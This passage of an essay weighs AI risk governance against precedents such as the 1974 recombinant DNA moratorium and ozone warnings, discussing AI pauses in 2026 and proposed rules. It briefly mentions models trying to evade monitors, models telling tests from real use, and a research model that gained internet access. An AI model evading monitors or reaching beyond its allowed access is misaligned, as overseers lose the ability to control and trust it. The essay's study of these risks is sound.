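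Even a good estimate of a risk does not settle whether to take it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk, known to the passengers, of killing everyone in the car. The decision also depends on how often the risk would be repeated. Engels and colleagues propose a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each new generation of AI carries a 1% risk and companies produce two generations a year, the half-life is about 34 years, but if each carries a 10% risk, it is just over three years.

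The physics precedent therefore supports the more modest demand that AI companies publish how often their monitors miss a model that is trying to evade them. The companies cannot yet calculate a Compton constant, but they can measure these miss rates by testing their monitors, much as aircraft makers test parts. The rates would not add up to a probability of catastrophe, but outsiders could check them.

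### The pause of 1974 and the pauses of 2026

Biologists stopped two kinds of experiment in 1974 until they had agreed on precautions, and everyone seems to have complied. If AI developers are in a similar position, they should be able to stop as well. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". No leading company did so. The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies before, and its examples included human cloning but not the 1974 moratorium.

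Two pauses had taken place by the end of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one of them, a training delay, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay is a sequel to what Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as a September call for a slowdown in AI development.

| | Biologists, 1974–75 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
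|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | The whole field | One company | One company |
| What stopped | Two types of experiment | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The main training run of its next model |
| Reason | A possible hazard, with no accident | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | Better security and alignment, with no incident |
| Length | About seven months | 11 days | At least six weeks |

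Anthropic's delay is the closest match to 1974, because in both cases people stopped before anything had gone wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

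A pause by one company does much less than a pause by a whole field, because the company's competitors can carry on. In 1974 a few laboratories did most of the relevant recombinant DNA research, and several of their leaders signed the letter calling for a pause. Those laboratories gave up some publications and perhaps priority for a discovery, whereas AI companies would give up revenue and investment, and possibly a national advantage.

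The biologists also knew how to use the time. They designed containment rules and began to develop bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. An AI company can improve its computer security in six weeks, but it is less clear what the company could learn about alignment in that time, especially if its models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

The NIH rules that followed the moratorium may be a better precedent than the moratorium itself. They made the biologists' voluntary scheme binding on every laboratory NIH funded. Amodei also wants legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the pacing of the most advanced work. No single funder has the power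 over AI companies that NIH had over biologists, so several governments would have to cooperate to enforce such rules.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a longer stop, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Dean Ball objected that somebody would still have to build such systems to study their safety, and that whoever had permission would hold a monopoly, which could also be dangerous. The biologists avoided this problem because they could study harmless bacteria while the risky experiments were paused.

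### The cases people remember

Boran's other examples include genetically modified food, the first electronic computers and "bicycle face", which Victorians thought women would get from cycling. She was collecting needless panics, so she included only fears that she thought had come to nothing. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and about ten years later scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica. The chemists were right about a harm nobody had yet seen, but their warning would never appear on a list of needless panics. Someone who wants to raise the alarm about AI can make the opposite mistake by collecting only warnings that proved correct.

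Selective memory can greatly distort how often past warnings seem to have been right. Suppose experts have given 100 warnings about new technologies, of which 20 were right and 80 wrong. If people remember 30% of the wrong ones, because they make funny stories, and 10% of the right ones, they will remember 24 false alarms and 2 good warnings. Only 8% of warnings will then seem to have been right, when the true share is 20%. If people instead remember 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the share will seem to be 43%.

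Some warnings are also hard to classify. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and very little failed. This could mean that the warning was exaggerated or that the repairs worked, and anyone counting false alarms has to decide whether to include it.

The eight cases have the same problem, and they provide less experience than their number suggests. Nobody has built an assembler or a mirror bacterium or fought a large nuclear war, and the outcome for AI is still open. People went ahead for long enough to see the result only with recombinant DNA and with the bombs and colliders. Even if those two were a fair sample of feared technologies, two good outcomes would rule out only disaster rates above 78% at 95% confidence. The reasons each turned out well are much more informative than the count.
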